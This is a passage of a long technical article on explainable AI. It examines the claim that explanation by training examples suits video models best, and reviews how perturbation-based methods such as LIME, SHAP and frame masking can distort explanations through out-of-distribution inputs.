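# Explanation by example: explaining a model's decision without altering its input

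## What explanation by example is, and the claim made for it

Explanation by example explains a single decision of a machine-learning model by showing other inputs, usually from the model's training data. It belongs to explainable AI, the field concerned with making models' decisions understandable to people. Suppose a neural network labels a short video clip "chopping onions". A common way to explain the label is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the clip that counted most towards the decision, perhaps the knife and the hand. An explanation by example would show, say, three training clips that the network treats as similar, or that shaped its decision, for the viewer to compare with the original. Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks*, argued that examples fit video more naturally than other explanations do, because the method leaves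 the input alone and the result looks like any other video.

### The machine learning involved

The network in this case is a classifier, a model whose output is one label from a fixed list. It computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. To train it, the builders assemble a large set of labelled clips. Kinetics, a standard dataset of human actions, started with 300,000 clips from YouTube, which its makers labelled by their titles. The builders then adjust the network's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. They don't write any rules for recognising onions.

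Training uses the loss and its gradient to make that adjustment. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the loss as a measure of how far a prediction is from its label. The loss is low when an onion clip gets a high score for "chopping onions" and high when "skiing" gets the higher score. The gradient gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Several kinds of heatmap start from a gradient computed for the pixels of a single clip, with the parameters held fixed.

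Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers to the next. The list that a clip produces at a given layer is its embedding at that layer. Two onion clips from different kitchens may share almost no pixels and still have similar embeddings, because training favours numbers that help distinguish labels. The distance between embeddings therefore roughly measures how differently the model treats two clips.

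Heatmaps and retrieved clips are both local explanations, which explain one decision, whereas a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. The input that led to the decision, here the onion clip, is called the query input.

Examples can relate to the query input in different ways. A similar example is a training example whose embedding is close to that of the query input. An influential example is one whose removal from training would noticeably change the decision. Prototypes are stored examples, or parts of them, that some models compare with each new input to reach a decision. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) groups representative instances, prototypes and image patches under the heading "by example" because all of them tie an output to concrete evidence in the dataset. In practice, the explanation has to be short. *Compact Example-Based Explanations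 for Language Models* (2026) starts from methods that rank the whole training set, and evaluates selections of 1, 5, 10 or 25 examples that support the prediction.

A generative model can also create examples from scratch. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) prefer natural examples, which come unchanged from a dataset, for two reasons. The generator is usually a deep network too, so a generated example explains one opaque model with another. Generated images also often look unrealistic, whereas a training example is plausible by definition.

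### Where the idea came from

Explanation by example is older than deep learning. Case-based reasoning, which Roger Schank and his students at Yale developed in the early 1980s, solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past one and adapting its solution. Such a system can explain a recommendation by showing the cases it retrieved. An ordinary neural network has no retrieved cases to show, because after training it computes its answer from its parameters. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) recounts how Caruana and colleagues combined the two in 1999, using a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. To explain a prediction, they took the patient's embedding at the network's hidden layer, the layer between input and output, and computed its straight-line distance to the embedding of every patient in the training data. They proposed the nearest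 patients as the explanation. The 1999 paper reported neither detailed results nor trials with users. At about the same time, a group at the Korean Advanced Institute of Science and Technology also used cases to explain a neural network's predictions, but with a different measure of similarity.

An Irish group took up the idea in the mid-2000s. In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) thought that actual training cases, offered as evidence for a prediction, make "a powerful and convincing form of explanation". Their claim is about how people respond to precedent, not whether a method alters its input. The 2019 argument for video added that consideration.

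### What Hiley, Preece and Hicks wrote

Hiley and colleagues survey ways of explaining networks that recognise human activity in video, and complain that most were borrowed from work on still images. They give explanation by example two short paragraphs, both about influence functions, which use derivatives of the loss to estimate how much each training example affected a decision. They note that the calculation is massive for a large image dataset, though approximations can still be informative. They call the method "the most naturally applicable to the video domain" because it does not try to alter the input and only requires that an input can be shown as an example. They add that the explanation can be presented in the same way as the model's input, without any processing.

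No experiment supports this claim. The work on influence functions that the paper discusses used images, and the paper cites no application to video. The claim is also in some tension with the paper's closing recommendations, which call for methods light enough to run close to real time.

The "therefore" depends on altering an input being a problem, but Hiley and colleagues do not explain in this passage why it is one. One possible reason appears in their discussion of LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs for many altered copies of the query input. They object that LIME is unstable because it cuts an image into segments and samples them at random, so two runs on the same image can give quite different explanations. Cutting up a video would cause the same problem. A more serious objection comes later, in their discussion of how researchers score heatmaps. Researchers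 usually remove the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and measure how far the model's performance drops, on the theory that a better heatmap produces a steeper drop. Hooker and colleagues had objected in 2018 that removal leaves artefacts, so the model is then working on images unlike those it was trained on. Hiley and colleagues report this as a fault in the scoring and never connect it with their passage on examples, although it is probably the best reason they had for preferring a method that leaves the input alone.

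They are also less critical of rival methods than the verdict suggests. They describe layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers to the pixels to produce a heatmap, as "inherently applicable" to video too. Their objection is that when a heatmap plays as a video, it is hard to tell whether a region is bright because of how it looks or how it moves. In their closing discussion, they wish for a heatmap display that people could view in the same way as the input. So they value being able to watch the explanation like the input at least as much as leaving the input unaltered.

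### Three senses of "altering the input"

Researchers may alter an input to compute an explanation, display it, or test it. They alter it for only some of these purposes more often than the 2019 passage suggests.

Perturbation-based methods, such as LIME and the most common form of SHAP, change the input many times and explain the decision from the resulting changes in output. SHAP uses these changes to divide credit for the output among the parts of the input. Relevance propagation and many gradient methods instead run the model on the unaltered clip and work backwards from the output. Leaving the input unaltered therefore gives examples an advantage over only some heatmaps.

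Displaying almost any heatmap alters the input by laying colours over the frames, even if computing the heatmap changed no pixels. Examples differ from every kind of heatmap in this respect. The harm is to how the viewer sees the clip, though, and a designer can reduce it by playing the original alongside.

Removing pixels to score a heatmap alters the input only after the explanation exists, so an artefact at this stage makes the score unreliable but doesn't change the explanation. Deleting pixels from the query input would not be a suitable way to score an explanation made up of three training clips. The corresponding test for an influential example is to remove it from the training data and retrain the model, which takes a lot of computation but leaves every input intact.

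### The argument in premises

Hiley and colleagues did not lay out their reasoning in steps, so what follows is a reconstruction. They made their point about artefacts in relation to testing. The reconstruction applies it to computing instead, where it would support their conclusion.

1. Perturbation-based methods rely on the model's outputs for altered versions of the query input.
2. Those outputs can reflect the alteration itself, and not only the loss of the feature that the method removed.
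3. Example methods run the model only on real inputs, so they escape that error.
4. A viewer can watch an example exactly as they would watch the query input.
5. In video, both alteration and overlay cost more than they do elsewhere.

Conclusion: examples are the form of explanation that suits video best.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and such methods are in use. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, explain video classifiers with two masks. One of their illustrations is a kitchen robot that must recognise "put down plate". An appearance mask marks the pixels to keep and blurs the rest. A motion mask marks the frames to keep and replaces each of the rest with a copy of the nearest kept frame. An optimiser adjusts both masks to keep as little of the clip as possible while the network still gives its original noun and verb.

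The same paper supports premise 2, even though it proposes a perturbation-based method. It favours blurring over blanking because a blurred clip stays closer to the training data, so a drop in confidence is less likely to come from the strangeness of the clip instead of the missing evidence. An input unlike the training data is called off-distribution, and the mistake it causes in the explanation is called a perturbation artefact. Vasu and colleagues also reject shuffling frames, because it creates movements that never happened, and blending them, because it leaves ghost images. People who design these methods evidently accept that the error exists. If they disagree with the 2019 argument, it is about whether careful design can make the error small enough.

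Premise 3 is too broad. It holds for the method of Caruana and colleagues, which needs only the embeddings of real patients, but not for some other methods of the same period. Keane and Kenny report that one of the Korean group's similarity measures weighted each input feature by setting it to zero and recording how far the network's prediction moved, summed over the training set. Nugent and Cunningham systematically changed the features of the query case, fitted a linear model to the network's outputs, and used its coefficients to decide which training cases counted as near. In both designs the user sees a real case, but the choice of case depends on altered inputs. An artefact could lead to the wrong case, and the user could not tell this from the case shown. The premise needs to be about how a method selects its examples, which the form of the explanation does not determine.

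Premise 4 is hard to dispute as a statement about display. How much it is worth to a viewer is another matter.

The conclusion depends most on premise 5. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, count it as an advantage of examples that they work in any domain and any modality. If so, examples would suit photographs and sound recordings as well as they suit video, and video can only be special because the alternatives do worse there. Hiley and colleagues give reasons to expect this but no measurement. The field also doesn't seem to have followed their advice. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, still called the explanation of video models underexplored, and divided most existing work into heatmap-style attribution and methods that discover higher-level concepts,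 a division that leaves out retrieved training clips.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that examples avoid one particular error and are easy to watch. The 2019 passage's conclusion that explanation by example "suits video best" also depends on an unstated assumption that an explanation without this error is faithful, meaning that it shows what actually produced the decision, and useful to the person who receives it.

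Examples can share several features without showing which one the model used. Suppose the three clips that explain "chopping onions" all show a knife moving quickly over a wooden board on a steel counter. The network may have relied on the movement or on the counter, and the clips fit both equally well. Poché and colleagues describe the same problem with two red, round objects, where a person may think the colour matters when the model used the shape. Cunningham and Nugent, who advocate explanation by example, had already conceded in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (2009) that the relevance of a retrieved case may not be clear to the user.

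Early evidence that explanation by example is useful is thin. Keane and Kenny found fewer than five papers with adequate user tests among all those they examined. Poché and colleagues could later cite several studies in which people found similar examples more convincing than other explanations. These studies support the use of examples, but how convincing people find an explanation is a poor guide to how faithful it is to the model. Hiley and colleagues cite a warning from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton that a heatmap that picks out the salient object perfectly may still give a false account of the model. A training clip that closely resembles the query input can mislead in the same way.

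## How altering an input distorts an explanation

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so removing the background of a photograph means replacing it with something else. Perturbation-based methods therefore always measure the model's response to a replacement. According to premise 2 of the 2019 argument, the replacement can affect that response more than the loss of what it covers.

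### What fills the gap

Occlusion, the simplest of these methods, slides a grey patch across the image, runs the model at each position, and records how far the score for the original label falls. A region counts as more important if covering it makes the score fall further.

LIME greys out a random selection of segments in each altered copy of the image. For each copy, it records which segments were left unaltered and the model's score. It then fits a linear model to these records, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses each segment's coefficient as its importance. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) used 800 copies per image and lists black, blur and the segment's own average colour as common fillings besides grey.

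SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payout among the players who earned it. Here the players are the features and the payout is the model's score. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present, and let d be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in score from adding i to S. The Shapley value is therefore i's average contribution over all the orders in which the features can be added one by one. Fifty segments give about a thousand trillion sets, so in practice SHAP estimates the value from a sample.

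The formula does not define v(S), whose value depends on how the absent features are filled in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives three common definitions. The first fills the absent features from a single fixed reference, such as an all-black image. The second averages the score over many fillings drawn from a reference collection, such as the training data. The third, the conditional definition, averages only over fillings that would naturally occur alongside the features still present. The second and third agree only if the features are statistically independent, which the parts of a photograph hardly ever are.

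Extremal perturbation reverses the procedure by searching for the region of a given size that keeps the score highest when everything else is blurred. It produces a region rather than a number for each part, but that region depends on how the model handles blur.

An invented example shows how much it can matter what fills the space left by a removed part. A model gives the correct label a score of 0.90 for an image of a head against a background. The score is 0.20 with only the background and 0.10 with neither part. With only the head, the score depends on what replaces the background. It is 0.30 with grey, because this model handles large grey areas badly, and 0.85 with a different but natural background. For simplicity, the other scores are the same with either filling.

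Two features can be added in two orders. Adding the background first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20, a contribution of 0.10. Adding it second raises the head-only score to 0.90, a contribution of 0.60 with grey filling but 0.05 with natural filling. The background's Shapley value is therefore (0.10 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.35 with grey filling and (0.10 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.075 with natural filling. The head's values are 0.45 and 0.725. Both pairs add up to 0.80, the difference between the scores with both parts and with neither, so checking the total would not reveal the problem. The model and the image are the same in both cases, yet switching from natural to grey filling raises the background's share of the credit from less than a tenth to almost half.

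The results of other methods also depend on what replaces the hidden region. Occluding the whole background gives it an importance of 0.60 with grey and 0.05 with a natural replacement. LIME, if it weighted all four versions equally, would give the same 0.35 and 0.075 as SHAP. A search for the smallest region that keeps the score above 0.80 would return only the head if the filling were natural, but would have to include at least some of the background if it were grey.

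### How researchers established the problem

The example assumes a model that handles grey badly. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed on a large scale that real models do. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network that classified 76.68% of test images correctly on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained from scratch on images with the same damage reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of what a network needs for the task. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the original network's lack of experience with such images. Anyone who scored heatmaps by deletion would instead conclude that the removed pixels held nearly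 all the evidence.

They turned this into a test for heatmaps called remove-and-retrain. For each heatmap method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, and trained five new networks on the result. A good method should find the pixels whose removal lowers the new networks' accuracy most. They tried 18 methods on three image datasets, which required 540 modified datasets. Three basic methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, had seemed to work without retraining but did no better than a random choice of pixels in this test.

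A small artificial problem shows how removing features without retraining the model can mislead. Only 4 of its 16 features carried information, and the ranking being tested deliberately put the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

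Later papers have criticised remove-and-retrain. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that a heatmap can give negative scores to pixels that count towards a rival label. If the test removes the highest-scoring pixels first, those pixels stay and may still outline the object. The retrained network can then do well by learning from the outline, which makes a sound heatmap look poor. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and remove the rest, but Hooker's group had already tried that version and found that it hardly separated the methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the test has a persistent bias related to blurriness. These objections weaken the test's conclusions about particular heatmap methods, but they don't affect the contrast between 0.5% and 63.53%, which came from removing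 random pixels without using a heatmap.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, raised a deeper difficulty. A retrained network is a different network from the one somebody wants to explain. When the original network's score falls, the cause is clearly its response to the changed input. They thought the harm lay in how people read the explanation, because people expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains a language model to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains its judgements by replacing each word with a special blank token. Every explanation uses the model's output for the blank. Because the training data never contained a blank, that output depends largely on the model's built-in tendencies and the settings of the training run, and it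 can also depend on the random numbers used to start training.

They also compared five ways of removing tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model reads. They trained each model ten times, removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens, and used accuracy to gauge how familiar the altered text still was to the model. Hiding tokens from the model's attention and replacing them with the blank token worked best. Replacing a token's embedding with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using the blank token. Averaging the model's output over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because plausible words should look the most familiar. One possible reason is that a plausible word can be evidence for a different label, which would lower accuracy even when the text is familiar to the model.

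One solution was to include heavily masked texts in training, with their original labels. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by as much as 22.9 points, while accuracy on ordinary test data fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The differences between ways of removing tokens almost disappeared. But only people who can retrain the model before using it can apply this solution.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied missingness bias, a systematic form of the error in which a model leans towards particular labels when parts of its input are missing. Researchers measure the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the model gives each label on ordinary inputs and how often it does so on altered ones. The divergence is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. Jain and colleagues found that the bias interfered with debugging.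 They suggested transformers as one way to avoid it, since a transformer handles an image as a collection of patches and can leave some out without painting over them.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out patches that did not matter to the diagnosis, the network switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A perturbation-based method would count those patches as evidence of a tumour. Across scans, the network still tended to predict "healthy" even when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

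Premise 2, that the error can occur, is therefore well supported for images and text. The premise doesn't cover the size of the error, which depends on the model and on how the removed parts of the input are filled in. Whether a repair can make the error negligible matters for the argument about video.

### Correcting the model's outputs

One kind of repair keeps the altered inputs but calibrates the model's confidence on them. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that ordinary classifiers lose calibration on the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use.

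ReCalX adjusts a number called the temperature. A classifier computes raw scores and converts them into probabilities, and dividing the scores by a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. ReCalX groups altered inputs into bands by the share of the input that has changed, and learns a temperature for each band. Learning these temperatures took only 200 labelled images. The table gives the largest calibration error at any level of alteration for four image classifiers on ImageNet, where zero is perfect.

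| Model | Fixed filling, before | Fixed filling, after | Blur, before | Blur, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.013 | 0.416 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.009 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

Vasu and colleagues prefer blurring to blanking. In the "before" columns, blurring disrupted three of the models far less than blanking did, but it made no difference for ResNet50. Calibrating on unaltered images alone is not enough, and for ViT it raised the largest error with fixed filling from 0.262 to 0.306.

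The explanations also improved, though by less. LIME's heatmaps for ViT became more stable under tiny changes to the image: average sensitivity fell from 1.498 to 1.155. In a retraining test on a table of electricity data, removing the three features that SHAP ranked highest raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX and 24% without it. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, reported that the corrected heatmaps also agreed better with the regions that people consider important for classifying the image. This is weaker evidence, because a model may rely on different regions than people do.

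Decker and colleagues also prove a bound on how far calibration error can distort a local explanation, but it guarantees very little in practice, so the case for ReCalX rests on the experiments. The bound is the sum of two terms, and the second, √(8 log(1/δ)), doesn't shrink as calibration improves. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this term is about 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference between two of them cannot exceed 4 anyway.

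Temperature is also limited because it never changes which label scores highest. If the model in the head-and-background example has only two labels, no temperature can raise its score of 0.30 for the greyed image above 0.50, let alone to 0.85. ReCalX can make the model less sure of its wrong answer, "healthy", but can't change that answer back to "tumour".

MCal, a method from Sridhar and colleagues, can reduce the bias that altered inputs introduce. It learns a linear correction that mixes the raw scores of all the labels. It trains on pairs of an input and an altered copy, and the target for the copy is the label the model gave the original. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often matched or beat remedies that need more computation, including retraining. Retraining was still best on the brain scans, where it reduced the missingness measure to 0.00067. Sridhar and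 colleagues also found that a model's built-in support for missing values made the bias worse on two of their three tabular datasets. This counts against relying on architecture alone to avoid the bias, even with transformers.

MCal needs the model's raw scores, which commercial services don't always provide. It can also overfit when there are many labels, because the correction for 1,000 labels has about a million parameters. If the random mask hides the tumour, MCal's target is still "tumour", although the model's confidence should drop without that evidence. The missingness measure compares only overall label frequencies, so a correction could restore those and still leave individual heatmaps wrong.

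### Filling the gap with something realistic

The other kind of repair tries to avoid strange inputs. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) did this only in part. They kept the usual grey or masked copies, but scored each by how closely it resembled the training data and multiplied the model's output by that score. Copies as strange as an entirely grey image had no weight. The researchers were sceptical of filling in the missing regions with generative models, because an image that looks plausible to a person may still be unusual for the model.

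POMELO, by Ademi and colleagues, keeps LIME's linear fit but replaces the greyed copies with variants from an image generator. The generator may alter the whole picture at once, so POMELO records how much each segment changed instead of whether it was present. Ademi and colleagues tested it on a network that classifies hair colour in small celebrity portraits, and measured how far different copies lay from the training data in the network's embedding space. The distance was 413 for untouched portraits, 398 and 415 for copies from their two main generators, 496 for blurred copies, 611 for grey ones and 717 for black ones. Pictures from an unrelated dataset of everyday objects and animals had a distance of 640, so by this measure portraits with black patches were further from the training data than those unrelated pictures were. The black patches also pushed the network towards answering "black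 hair".

Filling each segment with its own average colour scored 423, almost as well as the generators, and took much less computation. The argument for using generators therefore depends on whether they lead to better explanations. POMELO's explanations overlapped better with hand-drawn outlines of the relevant parts of the face, especially when its generator was a normalizing flow. But Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap shows agreement with people, not with the model's decision process. The flow needed about 5 seconds for 1,000 copies, compared with 2 for ordinary LIME and about 35 for a diffusion model.

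The repair makes the explanation depend on the generator, which has to be trained on the classifier's own data or something similar and reproduces whatever regularities those data contain. In an example from Ademi and colleagues, every blond celebrity in the dataset has blue eyes. The generator would always change hair and eyes together, so the explanation would mark both, even if the classifier used only hair. They see this as a useful warning about the data and accept that POMELO explains the model and the data together, but for someone who wants to know what the model used, marking the eyes is an error.

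A generator that fills in one region at a time can cause the opposite error. Suppose nearly all the cows in the training data stand on grass, and the classifier relies on the grass. If someone removes the grass from a picture of a cow, the generator fills the gap with more grass because the cow is still there. The classifier's score hardly changes, so the explanation wrongly treats the background as unimportant. Filling the region with grey would at least have shown that something there mattered.

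### The case for altering the input anyway

The cow example also shows that altering an input and running the model again is a useful experiment. If the score drops when the grass is changed to sand, the output depended on the grass. Observation alone often can't show which feature a model used. For example, if three training clips share a quick knife movement and a steel counter, a person can't tell from the clips which of these features the network used. Running the network on a copy of the query clip with a wooden counter would test whether the steel counter mattered.

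Hase and colleagues support part of this defence, saying that the cause of a drop in a single trained model is not ambiguous. In the invented example, it is true that this model's score falls to 0.30 when grey replaces the background. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the model uses the background as evidence for the label. An honest report would name the replacement along with the drop. A careful researcher would also try several replacements, because if grey, blur and three natural backgrounds all cause a large drop, an artefact of the filling is an unlikely explanation.

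The experiment shows only how the model behaves, and Sarpong and Commey warn against treating attributions as causal effects in the world. For example, a credit model's output may depend on a postcode even if moving to another address wouldn't make anyone more likely to repay a loan. But an explanation of a model's decision only has to concern the model, so being able to intervene is an advantage. Example methods can also intervene, by retraining the model without a chosen example, but this measures that example's effect on the model rather than the effect of changing the input.

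### Heatmaps that need no masking

Examples are not the only way to avoid alteration, since several kinds of heatmap leave the input alone too.

A plain gradient heatmap runs the model once on the unaltered image and computes how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network, where each of many small grids records how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. It weights the grids by their effect on the score, adds them up, and stretches the result over the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network to the pixels, using a rule that keeps the total constant from layer to layer. None of these methods removes part of the image and fills the gap, so a poor fill can't distort their explanations.

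Gradients describe only the effect of very small changes. If the model is already certain, the gradient can be close to zero for a pixel that belongs to the decisive object, because changing that pixel slightly would make no difference. Still, gradients leave the query input unaltered, just as examples do, so the argument for examples needs premise 4, about watching an example like any other input, to distinguish examples from gradients.

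Integrated gradients falls between the two groups. It starts from a reference image, usually black, and moves in small steps to the real one. With a black reference, the intermediate images are the photograph at increasing brightness. At each step the method computes the gradient for every pixel. It then averages each pixel's gradients over all the steps and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real and reference values. Hooker and colleagues used 25 steps.

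Integrated gradients never removes part of the image while leaving the rest intact, so it avoids the hard-edged patches of occlusion. But it still runs the model on altered images, and the darkest may be very unlike the model's training data. The pixel scores also depend on how the model responds to the black reference image, because they add up to the difference between the model's output for the photograph and its output for the reference. A pixel that is already black matches the reference, so it gets no credit even if the model relies on it, which would be a serious flaw in a heatmap for "black hair".

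Gradient methods can also alter the input. The two families that did clearly better than random in Hooker's retraining test both compute gradients for 15 copies of the image with slight noise added. One averages the squared gradients and the other takes their variance. The plain gradient, which uses the unaltered image, did no better than random. Cai's criticism of the test applies here, but these results don't support the idea that less alteration always means a better explanation.

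### Tests of explanations disagree

Researchers have proposed many tests for ranking all these methods by faithfulness, but the tests conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

- Infidelity uses the explanation's numbers to predict how far the score will change when the input changes. It is the average squared error of the predictions, so lower is better.
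- Sufficiency keeps only the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much of the score is lost. Lower is better here too.
- Comprehensiveness deletes those top features and measures the loss, so higher is better.

The proof uses a model with four features and a score of 20 for the full input. Each of the three explanations assigns a number to every feature, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness are measured using the top two features.

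| Importance given to the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one criterion. The top row gives the exact loss from removing each feature individually (12, 3, 2 and 1). But keeping only its top two features leaves a score of 1 out of 20, the worst of the three on sufficiency. Because the features interact, the effect of removing one is a poor guide to the score two features produce on their own.

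Because the scores in this example are exact and the model handles missing features well, better calibration or more realistic filling would not remove the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is not enough without specifying what the explanation is supposed to show, which should depend on how it will be used. They illustrate this with the notices that American lenders must send to people they turn down. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. But fixing either of the interacting factors would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either of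 the listed ones.

Ademi and colleagues scored heatmaps by deleting or restoring pixels in order of importance. Each version of LIME did best when the test used the same filling as the explanation. For example, explanations made with black patches won when the test used black, and the same was true of blur. A researcher could make almost any version look best by choosing the matching test, so Ademi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from their results.

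Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply only to explanations that score or select input features. An explanation made up of three training clips does neither, so these criteria can't show whether examples are more faithful than heatmaps.

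## What goes wrong when a video is masked or marked

Premise 5 of the 2019 argument is that altering an input, or laying a heatmap over it, has greater drawbacks in video than elsewhere. Altering a clip can go wrong in more ways than altering a photograph, because a clip contains movement as well as appearance, and almost any change to its frames also changes the movement, intentionally or not.

### How a model takes in a clip

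A video model rarely receives every frame. It takes a fixed number sampled from the clip, which is 16 for C3D (a network used in several experiments below) and 8 or 80 for some newer models. Most models can't accept a clip with a frame missing.

Models also differ in how they combine frames. Hiley and colleagues describe early systems that ran an image network on each frame and pooled the results, which lost the order of events. Recurrent networks keep the order by carrying a memory from one frame to the next. C3D uses 3D filters. An ordinary image filter is a small window that slides over the picture and responds to a learned pattern, such as a vertical edge. A 3D filter also spans a few neighbouring frames, so it can respond to such an edge moving right. Two-stream models have a second network for optical flow, an estimate of the speed and direction of motion in each part of the picture.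 Transformers such as TimeSformer cut the frames into patches and use attention, a calculation in which each patch takes in information from other patches in the same frame and in other frames. In all of these designs except pooling, changing one frame can alter what the model computes from neighbouring frames.

### What each kind of removal adds

Every way of removing something from a clip adds a false signal of its own.

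- **Blanking a region.** If the mask stays in one place, objects disappear behind it and come out again. If it follows an object, its edge moves, and a 3D filter may respond to the moving edge.
- **Blanking whole frames.** The entire picture changes abruptly twice, like a flash.
- **Dropping frames.** A fixed-length model can't run on the shorter clip. In a model that can, the action seems to jump or speed up.
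- **Freezing.** Copies of a neighbouring frame fill the gap. Every frame is real, but the movement stops and then jumps, and stillness may be evidence for a different action.
- **Shuffling or reversing.** Shuffling invents movements, as Vasu and colleagues object. Reversing keeps the movement smooth but can turn one action into another, so that closing a cupboard becomes opening it.

In *REVEX*, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) found that filling a region of a clip with black disrupted the clip so much that the networks could not identify the action, whichever region was filled. They switched to blurring the regions, and faded the edges of the masks because hard edges can look like new shapes.

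Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, compared ways of filling in missing frames. The table shows how much each one changed the model's label probabilities, measured as the Jensen–Shannon divergence multiplied by 10,000, where zero means no change. UCF101 contains YouTube clips of 101 actions, many recognisable from a single frame. The 174 classes of Something-Something depend much more on movement, for example "pushing something so that it almost falls off but doesn't".

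| Filling for the missing frames | UCF101 | Something-Something |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the previous kept frame | 3.6 | 107.6 |
| Copy of the next kept frame | 3.7 | 116.3 |
| Blend of neighbouring frames | 4.2 | 143.6 |
| All zeros | 10.6 | 189.7 |
| Average of the kept frames | 10.9 | 187.4 |

Freezing changed the output least on both datasets. All-zero frames changed it almost three times as much as freezing did on UCF101, but less than twice as much on Something-Something. The changes were about 30 times as large on Something-Something as on UCF101, although Wijayasingha used a different network for each, which may account for some of the difference between the datasets.

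These results count partly against premise 5. Removing the background of a photograph means inventing a replacement, but a frame removed from a clip can usually be replaced with a nearly identical real frame next to it. When little depends on movement, frames may be easier to remove than parts of a photograph.

A small change in the output isn't always a good sign, though, because the replacement may restore the missing evidence. A copied neighbouring frame shows the same knife and board, just as the generator put the grass back around the cow. *MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026) raises this objection to interpolation, which can recover a moving ball's position from the frames on either side.

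### How much of the need for motion was an artefact

Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) showed in *What Makes a Video a Video* that freezing a clip can give a badly misleading measure of how much a model relies on motion. When they replaced all 16 frames of each clip with copies of a single frame, C3D's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% on UCF101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics. The loss of motion may not account for the whole drop, because a frozen clip is also unlike the training data, and the copied frame may miss the moment that identifies the action.

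Huang and colleagues corrected for both problems without retraining C3D. For the first, they trained a generator to turn one frame into a 16-frame clip. It learned to match C3D's embeddings of the original clip at several layers, so its output could look wrong to a person as long as it produced the right response in C3D. The generator used no labels and no motion from the clip under test. For the second, they tried candidate frames one at a time and kept the one that gave the most confident prediction.

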